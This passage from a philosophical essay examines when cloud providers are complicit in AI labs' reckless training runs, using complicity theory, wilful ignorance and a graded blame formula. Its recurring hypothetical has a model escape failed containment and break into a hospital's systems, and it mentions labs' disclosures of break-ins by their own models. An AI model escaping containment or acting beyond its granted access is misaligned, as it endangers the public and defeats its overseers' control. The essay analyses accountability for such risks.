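Lawson would change the principle instead. He would hold people accountable when they *knowingly contribute* to a harm that their contributions together cause, even if none of them has it as a goal. He wants to include motorists who know they are adding to climate change, and his version would also include the indifferent hyperscaler. But it keeps the second half of Kutz's principle, so a company that supplied a fifth of the machines would be accountable for everything the training caused.

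Lawson softens this by allowing degrees of responsibility. The more someone's work forces them to treat the group's goal as worthwhile in itself, the more responsible they are. A land-mine company's vice-president has to do this all day, its engineer somewhat less, and its shipping clerk hardly at all. By this test, a technical partner would be more responsible than a lessor. The test fits recklessness less well, because nobody involved has to treat the danger as worthwhile. The nearest equivalent is probably treating speed as worthwhile, which some suppliers' work may require.

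### Complicity that comes from a role

Pauer-Studer has the opposite worry, that judging complicity by intentions misses people whose complicity comes from their role. Her main example is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the SS courts. At considerable personal risk, Morgen investigated corruption and unauthorised killings in the concentration camps and arrested the Gestapo chief at Auschwitz. He didn't intend to take part in the SS's crimes, but Pauer-Studer thinks he was complicit in them because he kept claiming to serve justice as a judge in a system that made justice impossible.

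She argues that some roles depend on a standard, as the role of judge depends on justice. Her principle is roughly that a person can't coherently claim such a role while staying in an institution that makes the standard impossible to meet. The principle applies whatever the person feels. She thinks Kutz's argument about Miriam relies too much on psychology, since some people can deceive themselves well enough to go on believing that they only work in the lab.

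Kutz could reply that Morgen had a relevant intention, because he meant to do his part in the SS's courts. Pauer-Studer answers that Morgen wavered between accommodation and defiance, so his intentions are an unreliable guide.

The idea also applies to some of the ways providers might describe themselves. Suppose a provider calls itself a lab's partner in safe AI, but it cannot find out whether the lab's containment works and has agreed to a timetable that leaves no room for testing. Even if its executives sincerely care about safety, the description is false, because a safety partner has to be able to make something safer. "We only rent out machines" is easier to defend, because a lessor has to deliver what it promised and keep it running, and it can do both even if the lab is reckless.

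I doubt that an incoherent self-image makes anyone complicit, though. A provider that openly says it doesn't care how labs behave has a coherent picture of itself, but it is no better than one that fools itself about safety. Pauer-Studer is also writing about people who hold professional roles inside an organisation. A hyperscaler isn't part of a lab in that way, although an engineer it sends to work there for a year might be.

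She calls her principle an indirect way of identifying complicity, and it seems most useful for testing excuses. For example, a technical partner that has spent two years designing chips for a lab can't coherently say that it only rents out machines.

### When a supplier becomes a co-principal

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* explains that co-principals adopt a wrongful plan as their own, and that their actions are part of the wrong itself. The lookout and the getaway driver in a bank robbery are co-principals. So are consultants who customise and install a biometric database that lets an oppressive regime track innocent people. By contrast, *What is complicity?* classes an engineer as a complicit collaborator if she helps build an oppressive system under threat of dismissal. Her work might be as skilled as the consultants', so technical skill can't be what makes someone a co-principal.

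The consultants adapted the database to the regime's wrongful use. Amazon adapts chips to Anthropic's training, so the two cases are comparable only if that training is itself wrong. Joint design alone therefore doesn't make a technical partner a co-principal in a lab's recklessness.

Atenasio has a theory of what would. He thinks people become responsible for what others do by *authorising* them to do it. Someone can authorise another person tacitly, by joining in a plan so fully that the others may reasonably take themselves to be acting on that person's behalf too. He suggests that this requires free and intentional membership in the plan, adequate knowledge of it, and a substantial contribution that aims to further it, though he leaves the exact conditions open. For reckless training, they might become:

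1. the provider freely joined a plan with the lab;
2. it knew that the plan included the unjustified risk;
3. it played a central part in deciding to take that risk, or in carrying out the part of the plan that created it.

A cloud provider that leases a lab all its machines at arm's length can still fail the first condition, and one that also invests in the lab usually fails it too. Atenasio points out that voters don't authorise everything their party does, because they must choose between imperfect candidates, but someone who campaigns and raises money for a party that openly promises an illegal war may well authorise the war. Similarly, an investor doesn't authorise each of a lab's decisions by buying shares, but might authorise a project by organising and paying for it while knowing it is reckless.

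A partner that helps to set the pace can meet all three conditions. Suppose a provider and a lab plan to launch a model together on the provider's cloud. A month before the launch, the lab's managers report that they can't fix the containment in time. The provider's executives refuse to move the date, and the two companies agree to go ahead. The wrong is accepting a danger to other people in order to save time, and the provider helped to decide that, even though nobody at the meeting wants any harm to result. Each company also goes ahead because it knows that the other will, so they meet Bratman's standard as well as Kutz's, and the provider is a co-principal.

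A cloud provider would not share a lab's purpose of training without containment if it had merely promised the lab a bonus for finishing by June, before anyone knew the containment needed repairs, and the lab's managers had then decided by themselves to skip them. The bonus gave the managers a reason to hurry, and the provider may have been foolish to offer it, but it didn't agree to train without containment. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this case from one in which the provider did agree, since they might learn of the deadline and the bonus but not of what anyone said at the meeting where the decision was made.

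A provider might try to protect itself with a clause saying that the lab alone is responsible for safety. Atenasio considers a husband who leaves a pile of money on a hitman's table and says it would be great if his wife died, but that he isn't asking on his own behalf. Nobody would take the disclaimer seriously. The clause wouldn't protect a provider that had insisted on the launch date either. The hyperscaler in the hospital case had no part in the managers' decision, so it doesn't need such a clause to avoid being a co-principal. The clause also wouldn't stop it from being complicit.

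## What must a provider know, and what can it see?

The managers in the hospital case had read their engineers' report when they refused to pause. The hyperscaler probably hadn't read it, so whether it was complicit depends on what else it knew or should have found out.

Under Lepora and Goodin's minimum standard, a provider can be complicit if it knew, or could and should have known, both that it was contributing and that the lab was acting wrongly. For a company that rents out a training cluster, the first condition is seldom in doubt, but the second is much harder to establish because careful and reckless training can use the same machines for the same number of hours.

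Lepora and Goodin explain in *On complicity and compromise* that an agent "should have known" something only if it could have found it out and should have spent the time and effort to do so. Suppose the hyperscaler had reason to ask about containment but didn't, the managers would have lied if it had, and it had no other way to learn the truth. Then it could not have known, so on this definition it isn't complicit in the recklessness. We can still criticise it for not asking, since it didn't know the managers would lie.

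The timing of a provider's knowledge also matters. Brock (2016), in *Consumer Complicity and Labor Exploitation*, quotes Lepora and Goodin's view that we should assess a situation by "what can be known by the actor at the time she acts". A provider that leases out machines for six months acts throughout the lease, because it keeps them running. It may have no reason for concern when it signs but plenty of reason by the fourth month.

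### Ignorance and wilful ignorance

A provider has *actual knowledge* of the danger if its chief executive has read the engineers' report. A provider without such knowledge may still be culpably ignorant. One kind of culpable ignorance is *wilful ignorance*, in which someone suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it.

Greenberg's *Review of Criminally Ignorant* describes a shopkeeper whose friend offers him brand-name trainers very cheaply, calling them factory off-cuts. The shopkeeper correctly suspects that they are stolen but asks no questions because he wants to resell them at a profit. The English offence of handling stolen goods requires knowing or believing that the goods are stolen, and the shopkeeper only suspects it. A court can convict him anyway because he deliberately avoided finding out.

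Courts usually justify this by holding that a wilfully ignorant person is as culpable as one who knows. Sarch (2019), in *Criminally Ignorant*, argues that the doctrine is only partly justified because, as Greenberg explains, some people have a good reason or an excuse for not finding out. On Sarch's account, wilful ignorance is as bad as knowledge when someone culpably violates a "duty to reasonably inform oneself", which begins when they suspect the truth. Another review, *Sarch, Alexander. Criminally Ignorant* (2020), describes the culpability of taking the risk and the culpability of failing to inquire as adding up to that of knowing.

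Suppose an engineer from the lab tells the hyperscaler's account manager over lunch that the containment isn't really working. If the account manager tells his colleagues not to ask about it because the answer might oblige them to switch off the cluster, he is wilfully ignorant. If he means to ask but forgets, he is negligent. If he realises that he will probably never get round to asking and doesn't care, he is reckless. *Iterated Reckless Ignorance as a Substitute for Knowledge*, a chapter of Sarch's book, argues that these lesser failures can be culpable too, and that courts should go beyond existing doctrine to reach them. Lepora and Goodin's minimum already covers them if the account manager could have found out.

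Greenberg prefers a simpler explanation of why wilful ignorance is no defence. He thinks ignorance excuses people only when it explains what they did. If you drive off and run over a neighbour's dog asleep under your car, your ignorance explains what you did. If you run it over because you are blind drunk, you may not have known it was there either, but your drunkenness explains what happened. The shopkeeper bought the trainers for the profit and avoided asking about them for the same reason, so ignorance doesn't explain the purchase.

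This suggests asking what the hyperscaler would have done if it had known. If it would have kept the cluster running for the rent anyway, its ignorance doesn't seem to explain much of its conduct. But a greedy provider with no reason to suspect its customer may also have been willing to do that. It seems harsh to deny that provider an excuse because of what it would have done in other circumstances, so Sarch's question about suspicion is still needed.

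Some philosophers would deny that people can be culpably ignorant of something they never suspected. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a debate about whether people can be to blame for a wrong without being aware that it is wrong. If they can't, the forgetful account manager may escape blame for the training, though he could be to blame for an earlier choice, such as ignoring a reminder. The debate matters less to an accuser who can show wilful ignorance.

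It is also hard to say how much a provider should investigate. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) notes that a duty to question all one's beliefs would be poor advice, while a duty to reflect to "some reasonable degree" is too vague to help. Brock asks whether a shopper should suspect deception if a garment is labelled "Made in the USA" but its parts came from sweatshops abroad. She leaves this open, assuming only that reasonable consumers know, in general, about working conditions around the world. A hyperscaler should investigate more than a shopper, because it is making a single decision about billions of dollars of machines and can afford to have somebody check.

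Diamantis, in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, points out that corporations can also spread information so thinly across employees that nobody "knows" it. The hyperscaler's network team might see odd traffic while its account manager hears the lunchtime remark, and neither may think much of it. Hormio, in *Culpable Ignorance in a Collective Setting*, similarly explores how an organisation's practices affect what people know about the effects of their actions. If the hyperscaler gives the team and the manager no way to share what they noticed, that may be an innocent oversight the first time. It looks more like wilful ignorance if executives designed the company that way to avoid hearing bad news.

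### What the machines reveal

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what providers can learn about customers without reading their code or data. It draws on public documents, privacy policies and six interviews with commercial providers. It finds that most of the useful information is data that providers already collect for billing and maintaining their machines.

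| Information | Does the provider usually have it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Names, billing details, login locations | Yes | Who the customer is, though customers can falsify much of this |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | The most computing the customer could have done |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Whether the work looks like training |
| Activity inside each machine | Sometimes | A closer estimate of the computing done |
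| Code, training data, training settings | No | What the lab is training, and how |

A provider can estimate the size of a training run from its invoices. It multiplies the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the rental time, and the fraction of top speed the chips are likely to reach. For example, 50,000 chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, running for 90 days at 34% of that speed, perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The result is an upper limit for any single run, because the lab may have divided the time between several models.

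Power and network records help a provider tell what kind of work a customer ran. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of communication between them and little traffic to the outside. In one set of experiments, software trained on such records could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy under research conditions. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A lab can also disguise its work, usually by making it less efficient.

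None of this shows whether the lab is careful. Heim and colleagues found that without direct access to the customer's code or data, a provider can't verify which data a model learned from or whether the lab ran a particular safety test. It also can't measure a model's dangerous abilities from electricity use. A lab that tests every version for hacking skills and one that never tests might look much the same to the provider.

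In the hospital case, the hyperscaler might have noticed the machines contacting outside systems when the model began to get out, because providers meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster. Such traffic would have been unusual in a training run of the 2024 type. But a lab that trains agents to use the web has ordinary reasons to send it, and a provider couldn't tell an ordinary web search from an attack by metering alone. The traffic could therefore justify suspicion and a question to the lab, but it wouldn't amount to knowledge of recklessness.

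A provider that supplies only part of a run sees less. In the example with four suppliers, Cedar knows about its own 30 units but may not know that the lab has 120 more. A provider can learn more from its other ties to the lab than from the machines. A technical partner's engineers may hear about safety problems while working with the lab's staff. A provider that sells a finished model through its own cloud can test it as any customer could, so it would find it harder to claim ignorance of the model's abilities after release than during training.

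### Four roles for providers

Heim and colleagues collected this evidence to support a proposal. They argue that compute providers should have legal obligations and ethical responsibilities in AI development, and they suggest four roles:

1. *securers*, who protect models and data from theft;
2. *record keepers*, who store information about customers and their use of the machines;
3. *verifiers*, who check customers' identities and whether their work matches what they have declared;
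4. *enforcers*, who limit or cut off computing power for customers that break the rules.

Providers already do much of the first two. Keeping records doesn't require anyone to check them, so a provider can have evidence on its servers that no employee has looked at. It would be odd to say that the provider knows everything in its logs, but logs make the information easy to find, which matters when we ask whether the provider should have known.

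Heim and colleagues based their US case study on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order required developers to report large training runs and directed the government to make cloud providers report foreign customers who trained very large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large clusters to assess whether certain customers intended to train the biggest models, and to be able to shut down the machines those customers used. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, puts its main duties on developers, who must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state.

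These American efforts have left providers with fewer legal duties to investigate their customers than Heim and colleagues hoped. The moral standard is no lower, because it depends on what a provider can find out and how much effort the danger justifies. SB 53 may raise that standard slightly, since a provider can now read a large lab's safety framework without asking for it.

### Microsoft's review of an Israeli military customer

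A recent case shows what a provider can learn by checking its own records. In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that an Israeli military surveillance agency was using Microsoft's Azure cloud. Amnesty International identifies the agency as Unit 8200 and describes a system that stored and analysed millions of civilian phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank.

In a statement first published in May, Microsoft (2025) reported that it had looked into the Israeli military's use of its technology by interviewing dozens of employees, assessing documents and hiring an outside firm. It found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI services to harm people in the Gaza conflict. It acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what Israel's Ministry of Defense did on other companies' clouds. On 15 August it opened a second,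 formal review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling, because the Guardian had made "additional and precise allegations".

On 25 September, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit within Israel's defense ministry, according to Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025). In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to employees, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company had not opened the ministry's content at any point. The review had focused on Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. He said they contained evidence that supported "elements" of the Guardian's report, including information about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. The review was still going on when he wrote.

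Smith also thanked the Guardian, whose sources outside Microsoft "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". This "could not" is ambiguous in Lepora and Goodin's terms. Microsoft was unable to read encrypted files if the customer alone held the keys. But if Microsoft was able to read them and had promised not to, it *could* have known what they contained, and the promise is a reason to think it didn't have to find out. A strong enough reason would excuse Microsoft, but Microsoft would have to weigh that reason against the harm it suspected.

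The first review had also covered internal documents, so the second may have succeeded because the reviewers knew what to look for. A similar tip might help a lab's cloud provider. If the engineer in the hospital case had named the night the model first got out, the provider could have checked its traffic records for that night. The comparison is limited, though, because heavy storage use is some evidence for an allegation about storing phone calls, but invoices can't show that a lab has ignored a warning.

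### What the labs disclosed in 2026

Since the summer of 2026, providers have also been able to read OpenAI's and Anthropic's own accounts of break-ins by their models. A provider that rents machines to either lab can no longer claim that it never imagined such break-ins.

But a provider can know about a past failure without knowing that a lab is being reckless now. Both labs announced fixes along with the failures. A provider that reads these accounts might reasonably worry less about OpenAI than about a lab that has published nothing, since silence can mean either that nothing went wrong or that nobody checked. Treating every disclosure as proof that the lab's suppliers knew of continuing wrongdoing would also give labs a reason to stop disclosing.

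The published details are more useful as a source of questions. A provider that has read them can ask a customer, without opening its files, whether it monitors its tests, who checks that a test environment is offline, and who has the authority to stop a run. Heim and colleagues note that AI companies have growing incentives to obscure what they report, so the answers may be unreliable. Even so, the answers make it harder for a provider to say that it could not have found out, especially if the customer is evasive and the provider doesn't follow up.

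A provider that signed a lease in 2025 had less reason to ask about runaway agents than one that renews the same lease in 2027.

### Providers that build frontier models

Google, Amazon and Microsoft all develop their own AI models, so each employs people who understand how a training run can go wrong. A provider that trains frontier models should therefore be quicker to see what a disclosure means or why an evasive answer is worrying, just as a landlord who is also an electrician should notice dangerous wiring that another landlord might miss. Lepora and Goodin's definition supports this, because such a provider can find out more with the same effort.

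One objection is that this penalises expertise and would encourage providers to stay ignorant of AI safety. Staying ignorant wouldn't help them much, because an arm's-length lessor renting out billions of dollars' worth of chips can afford to hire an outside expert.

A more serious objection is that a lab has good reason to hide its methods from a competitor. Google can't work out how Anthropic tests Claude from how it tests its own models, and Anthropic may reasonably want Google's cloud staff not to share what they learn with Google's model developers. This suggests holding providers that develop their own models to a higher standard for knowing about general risks, but not for knowing facts that only the lab has. Google's safety researchers can read OpenAI's published account and advise the cloud division on what to ask customers without seeing any customer's secrets.

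Heim and colleagues worry more about the motives of providers with close ties to labs. They think a provider and a lab that both gain from fast progress have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting. They suggest outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers. Even without collusion, a provider that has invested in a lab has a motive to avoid learning anything that would oblige it to slow the lab down. If it fails to ask an obvious question, wilful ignorance is a more plausible explanation than it would be for a provider that only rents out computing power and earns the same rent whether or not the lab slows down.

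### The case against closer inspection

There are good reasons for providers not to read the labs' data. A lab's cluster may hold conversations with millions of users, who haven't agreed to let a cloud company read them. It also holds the model itself, and each additional person with access could steal it or lose a password. Inspecting a dangerous model to make the public safer might therefore make it easier for criminals to obtain.

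Another worry is that governments can demand any extra information providers collect about their customers. Heim and colleagues report that in 2022 the United States used its foreign surveillance powers to order Microsoft to provide access to more than 42,000 accounts. They also cite a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to assist state intelligence work when directed. A foreign lab might move to a country with weaker oversight rather than let an American company look inside its cluster.

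Even technical records can reveal something about a customer's data, but Heim and colleagues think the privacy cost of their proposal is manageable because it concerns only a few large companies. European data protection law, for example, mainly protects individuals. This argument is reasonable for chip counts and power use but weaker for code and data, and Heim and colleagues themselves consider direct access to those unacceptable.

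They have more hope for *confidential computing*, which uses protected areas inside chips to hide data even from the company that owns the machine. A lab might use it to prove that it had run a certain safety test without revealing anything else. In 2024 nobody had fully validated these methods for real training runs. Confidential computing can also make it harder for a provider to know what its customers do. In Sarch's sense, a provider has a good reason for its ignorance if it offers the technology to protect customers, but not if it installs the technology after hearing about a reckless customer so that it will have nothing to report.

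Confidentiality gives a provider a strong reason not to read a lab's files, but a much weaker reason not to ask the lab how it contains its models. The lab can decline to answer, perhaps only because it doesn't trust a competitor with the details. In that case, the provider could ask it to show them to an outside evaluator that both companies trust.

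## How blameworthy is a provider on the Lepora–Goodin scale?

Two providers can be complicit in the same reckless training run and deserve very different amounts of blame. One may have failed to ask an obvious question, while the other read the engineers' report and kept the cluster running. Lepora and Goodin offer a method for grading such differences in *On Complicity and Compromise*. Writing about the Rwandan refugee camps, they argue that some aid organisations were more complicit than others, and that some acts of complicity are worse than others, so even if every organisation there was complicit, some may still have done something especially wrong.

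### From association to joint wrongdoing

Lepora and Goodin begin by separating several kinds of involvement that people tend to lump together. Lepora and Goodin (2011), in *Grading complicity in Rwandan refugee camps*, had already distinguished cooperation, collaboration and collusion from connivance and condoning. The book has a longer list, which *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets out roughly as follows:

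| Form of involvement | What the agent does | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Contiguity | Is physically close to the wrongdoer | Complicity only if it contributes |
| Consorting | Keeps company with the wrongdoer | Complicity only if it contributes |
| Condoning | Forgives the wrong | Complicity only if it contributes |
| Connivance | Overlooks the wrong and tacitly allows it | Complicity only if it contributes |
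| Collaboration | Goes along with a wrongful plan that others made | Complicity |
| Complicity simpliciter | Knowingly contributes in some other way | Complicity |
| Collusion | Joins with others in a secret plan | Joint wrongdoing |
| Conspiracy | Shares in planning the wrong | Joint wrongdoing |
| Co-operation | Shares the plan and carries out a different part of it | Joint wrongdoing |
| Full joint wrongdoing | Shares both the plan and the action | Joint wrongdoing |

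The first four can occur with or without complicity, depending on whether they contribute to the wrongdoing. Suppose a cloud company that doesn't supply the hospital lab hears about the engineers' report and says publicly that every lab has such problems. If the lab's managers never notice the remark, the company has condoned the recklessness without being complicit in it. If the remark reassures them and they carry on partly for that reason, the company has contributed to the recklessness.

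In the Rwandan camps, the principal wrong was the militias' use of refugees as human shields. Lepora and Goodin class the militia leaders as co-principals, along with radio journalists who approved of the plan and adapted their broadcasts to help it work. Zaire's government was a collaborator because it let the perpetrators of the genocide cross the border with heavy weapons and helped them buy more.

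The aid organisations are harder to classify. One water specialist said of his work in the camps, "I bring the equipment, I show them how to use it and I'm done." Lepora and Goodin think connivance may be the right word for individual workers who shut their eyes like this, but too weak for the organisations, which knew, or should have known, that the militias would divert some of the aid. The organisations were guilty of complicity simpliciter, because they gave material support without adopting the militias' plan.

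A hyperscaler that knowingly keeps a reckless lab's cluster running belongs in the same category. It would become a collaborator if it turned off a network alarm that was interrupting the run at the managers' request. The provider that refused to move the launch date and agreed with the lab to go ahead without containment was a co-principal.

The formula for blame covers only the complicit agents in the middle of this range, not co-principals or people who contribute nothing.

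### The formula

According to Lepora and Goodin, blame for an act of complicity is a function of four things: the badness of the principal wrong, the secondary agent's responsibility for contributing to it, the extent of the contribution, and the extent to which the agent shares the principal's purposes. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* writes the function out as:

**blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)**

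The result is *pro tanto* blame, so an agent with a high score may still have done the right thing overall.

*Badness* measures how bad the wrong is, not how much the wrongdoer is to blame. In Lepora and Goodin's example, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots another woman, and Jim shoots her. Jim did the worse thing, since killing is worse than inducing someone to kill. But Sam is more to blame, because he acted freely and Jim acted under duress. Lepora and Goodin think the law is wrong to tie an accessory's blame to the principal's, because each person's blame depends separately on the wrong they contributed to.

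This matters when a lab has an excuse that its provider lacks. If someone had used threats of violence to make the hospital lab's managers continue the training, the managers might not be to blame, but their excuse would not cover a hyperscaler that knew the danger and was free to stop.

It is harder to separate how wrong an act is from how blameworthy the person is when the act is reckless than when it is a killing. The person's knowledge of the risk is part of what makes a reckless act wrong, and it is also a reason to blame them. For a training run, it seems simplest to rate badness by how large and how unjustified the risk to other people was.

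*Responsibility* depends on voluntariness and on the two kinds of knowledge, or culpable ignorance, that complicity requires. If any of these is completely missing, the agent bears no responsibility and no blame. Lepora and Goodin leave some doubt about whether responsibility comes in degrees above that threshold, because they ask how far an agent exceeds it only "insofar as it is scalar".

*Shared purpose* comes in degrees, depending on how far the agent's purposes overlap with the principal's, how strongly the agent holds them, and how much they guide what the agent does. Soyo_Kim (2025), in *Lepora and Goodin (2013). On Complicity and Compromise (5) Responsibility for Complicity*, reproduces an example in which a woman drugs her husband so that she can see her lover, using drugs that a doctor knowingly prescribed. If the doctor is the lover, he shares her purpose. If he wants to use the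 husband for research, he shares only her means. If he does it for a large fee, he shares neither, and would be glad if she lost the prescription and had to pay for another. Lepora and Goodin think he is complicit in all three versions.

A provider that only wants the rent is like the doctor who wants the fee. It would be happy for the lab to waste a month of computing and rent the cluster for longer. A provider that wanted a huge training run to test its new chips would be more like the researcher.

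### The parts of a contribution

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* lists six things that determine the size of a contribution: centrality, proximity, reversibility, timing, planning role and responsiveness. The book's fourth chapter defines them more fully.

We measure a contribution's **centrality** by listing the ways the wrong might happen and weighting each by its probability. Centrality is the share of the total probability that comes from ways requiring the contribution.

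In the four-supplier example, the lab can complete its run with any three of Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood. Assume that Alder delivers its machines and that each of the others independently has a 10% chance of failing to deliver. There is a 72.9% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) that the other three all deliver, in which case the lab doesn't need Alder. There is a 24.3% chance (3 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9) that exactly one of them fails, in which case it does. If two or more fail, the run can't happen. The run is therefore possible in 97.2% of cases, and Alder's centrality is the share of those cases in which the lab needs it, which is 24.3 divided by 97.2, or 25%.

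If the others each had only a 1% chance of failing, Alder's centrality would be about 3%, even though Alder would be doing the same thing. Lepora and Goodin say that centrality also depends on the magnitude of the contribution, so Alder's 30% of the calculations still counts. But it isn't obvious how to combine a 30% share of the work with a 3% chance of being needed.

The hyperscaler in the hospital case is easier to place on the scale because it supplied the lab's only cluster, so its contribution in the final week was highly central on either measure.

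**Proximity** concerns a contribution's place in the causal chain. An early contribution is less proximate because more choices and chance events have to go a certain way before the wrong occurs. Compute usually comes early. When the hyperscaler signed the lease, the lab still had to design the model and start training, the containment had to fail, and the managers had to refuse to fix it.

But the hyperscaler also kept the machines on after that refusal, when the lab had already made the wrongful decision and needed only power and working chips to carry it out. Because the lease was a distant contribution and the electricity in the final week a close one, it is better to score them separately than to average the whole six months.

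**Reversibility.** An irreversible act can be a strong contribution even if it comes early, because it locks in what follows. In the Rwandan case, the worst contribution was setting up the camps without separating the militias from the civilians. Once everyone had settled, separating them was practically impossible, and people officials had accepted as refugees kept that status and its legal protection.

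Compute is much easier to take back than a weapon, which the seller can't recall. A provider can physically switch off a cluster at any time until the training run ends, even if its contract forbids it. After that, the lab can copy the finished model to another company's machines, and the provider can do little about it. On this measure, supplying compute for an unfinished run is a smaller contribution than selling a weapon.

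A provider deserves credit for signing a lease that lets it stop a run, even if it never does, because the lease left it free to respond to bad news. If the provider later hears bad news and does nothing, its inaction is a new contribution, and it bears more responsibility for that contribution than for the lease because it now knows more.

Contributions can come before, during or after a wrong. A provider supplies compute throughout training, so much of its contribution comes during the wrong. In their précis of the book, Lepora and Goodin also grade contributions by how frequent they are, and a cluster that runs day and night for months would presumably rank high.

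A contribution made after a wrong can matter only if the wrong continues or happens again. If the hyperscaler renewed the lease on the same terms after the hospital break-in, the renewal couldn't contribute to that break-in, but it could encourage the managers to take the same risk with their next model.

**Planning role.** *Plan-makers* help to design the wrong, while *plan-takers* follow a plan that others made. Lepora and Goodin compare a scientist who helps plan a nuclear bomb with one who does a technical job on it to someone else's specification, purely for pay. Both are complicit, but only the first is a plan-maker. A lessor is at most a plan-taker. A technical partner may have helped to plan the training, but it is a plan-maker in the wrong only if the plan included going without containment.

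**Responsiveness.** A plan-taker that adopts a plan keeps track of what the others are doing and adjusts to help the plan succeed. One that merely accepts it does only what the plan requires. An arm's-length lessor delivers the machines in its contract, while a technical partner might rewrite its software overnight to save a failing training run.

The fourth chapter discusses planning role, responsiveness and shared purpose as parts of an agent's *mental stance*, whereas the reading notes list the first two under contribution. They could reasonably be either, since a partner that works overnight helps more and also shows that it wants the run to succeed. Anyone scoring a provider should therefore avoid counting the same enthusiasm twice.

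### Scoring some invented providers

We now apply the formula to three suppliers to the same reckless lab. All the inputs below are invented and aren't estimates for real companies. Responsibility and contribution run from 0 to 1, badness and shared purpose from 0 to 10.

| Provider | Responsibility | Badness | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm's-length lessor | 0.6 | 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.4 |
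| Investor-supplier | 0.8 | 8 | 0.6 | 1 | 4.64 |
| Wholly coerced supplier | 0 | 8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The lessor should have asked about containment but didn't. It wants only the rent, so the second half of the formula adds zero, and the lessor's blame is 0.6 × 8 × 0.5 = 2.4.

The investor-supplier has heard more about the lab's safety problems, so its responsibility is higher. It has also lent the lab money to rent the machines, which makes its contribution slightly larger. Its shared purpose is 1 because it would mildly prefer the lab to put speed ahead of containment. The first half of the formula gives 3.84 and the second gives 0.8.

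The coerced supplier contributes more than either of the others, but it had no choice, so it gets a score of zero.

The investor-supplier has nearly twice the lessor's score. To see why, we can give it the lessor's inputs one at a time:

| Change to the investor-supplier | New score | Fall from 4.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility from 0.8 to 0.6 | 3.48 | 1.16 |
| Shared purpose from 1 to 0 | 3.84 | 0.80 |
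| Contribution from 0.6 to 0.5 | 4.00 | 0.64 |

Responsibility makes the most difference, partly because it multiplies both halves of the formula. Most of that difference comes from the assumption that the investor knew more. If the investor knew no more than the lessor, its responsibility should probably be 0.6 as well. If it wants a higher share price but doesn't want the lab to cut corners, its shared purpose should be zero. With both changes, its score is 2.88, not far above the lessor's.

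The lessor's score can also change a lot during one lease. If it has no reason to doubt the lab when it signs, its responsibility for the recklessness is zero and it gets no blame. Suppose an account manager then hears at lunch that the containment isn't working and doesn't follow it up. If we set both responsibility and contribution at 0.5, the score is 2. If the lessor later reads the engineers' report and keeps the machines on, we might raise responsibility to 0.9 and contribution to 0.7, since the lab now has no time to find another cluster. The score is then 5.04, higher than the investor-supplier's, although the lessor owns no shares and still wants only the rent.

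These cases assume that responsibility comes in degrees. If it is all or nothing, and both providers have crossed the threshold, each has a responsibility value of 1. The lessor then scores 4 and the investor-supplier 5.8, so the gap is smaller in both absolute and proportional terms.

If two suppliers serve the same run, badness can't explain why one is worse than the other, but it strongly affects both their scores. Someone who thinks the lab took a modest risk might put badness at 2, which gives the original lessor a score of 0.6. Someone who thinks the lab endangered thousands of people might put badness at 10, which gives the lessor a score of 3. People who argue about how much to blame cloud providers may therefore agree about everything the providers did and disagree only about the lab.

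The eventual harm shouldn't change the score, because Lepora and Goodin judge agents by what they could and should have expected when they acted. The hyperscaler would be just as blameworthy for its last week of service if the model had, by luck, failed to get into the hospital.

This fits awkwardly with one of their examples. A scientist sells a component of an atomic bomb to two governments. One tests its bomb in the middle of the ocean, and the other uses it against thousands of civilians. Lepora and Goodin say the sale to the second government is worse, other things being equal. But if the scientist couldn't have told the governments apart, their rule about judging in advance implies that the two sales were equally bad. The example seems right only if the scientist could have seen what each government was likely to do. Similarly, a provider that leases to a careful lab and a reckless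 one is more to blame for the lease to the reckless lab only if it could have told the labs apart.

### Problems with the arithmetic

In his review, Slim praised the book and expected its framework to help people think through their own predicaments, but he noted the book's "penchant for formulas" and called the framework "a bit clunky". He preferred the chapters that set up the thinking behind it. His preference seems right, because the formula has several faults that the ideas behind it don't share.

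Badness has no natural units, so the choice of a scale from 0 to 10 is arbitrary, and it can change which provider scores as more blameworthy. Suppose two fully responsible providers supply the same lab, whose wrong has a badness of 8. The first has a contribution of 0.6 and no shared purpose, so it scores 4.8. The second has a contribution of 0.3 and a shared purpose of 3, so it scores 2.4 + 3, or 5.4. If we measure badness from 0 to 100 instead and leave shared purpose at 3, the lab's wrong becomes 80. The first provider then scores 48 and the second 27, so changing only the units of badness reverses their order.

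The second half of the formula also leaves out how bad the wrong is. Suppose a provider fully shares in the blame-making conditions (responsibility of 1), with a contribution of 0.3 and a shared purpose of 3. If the lab's wrong has a badness of 1, perhaps because it skipped a minor test, the provider scores 3.3. If the badness is 9, it scores 5.7, so the blame less than doubles when the wrong is nine times as bad. Yet it seems much worse to want a lab to endanger thousands of people than to want it to skip a minor test.

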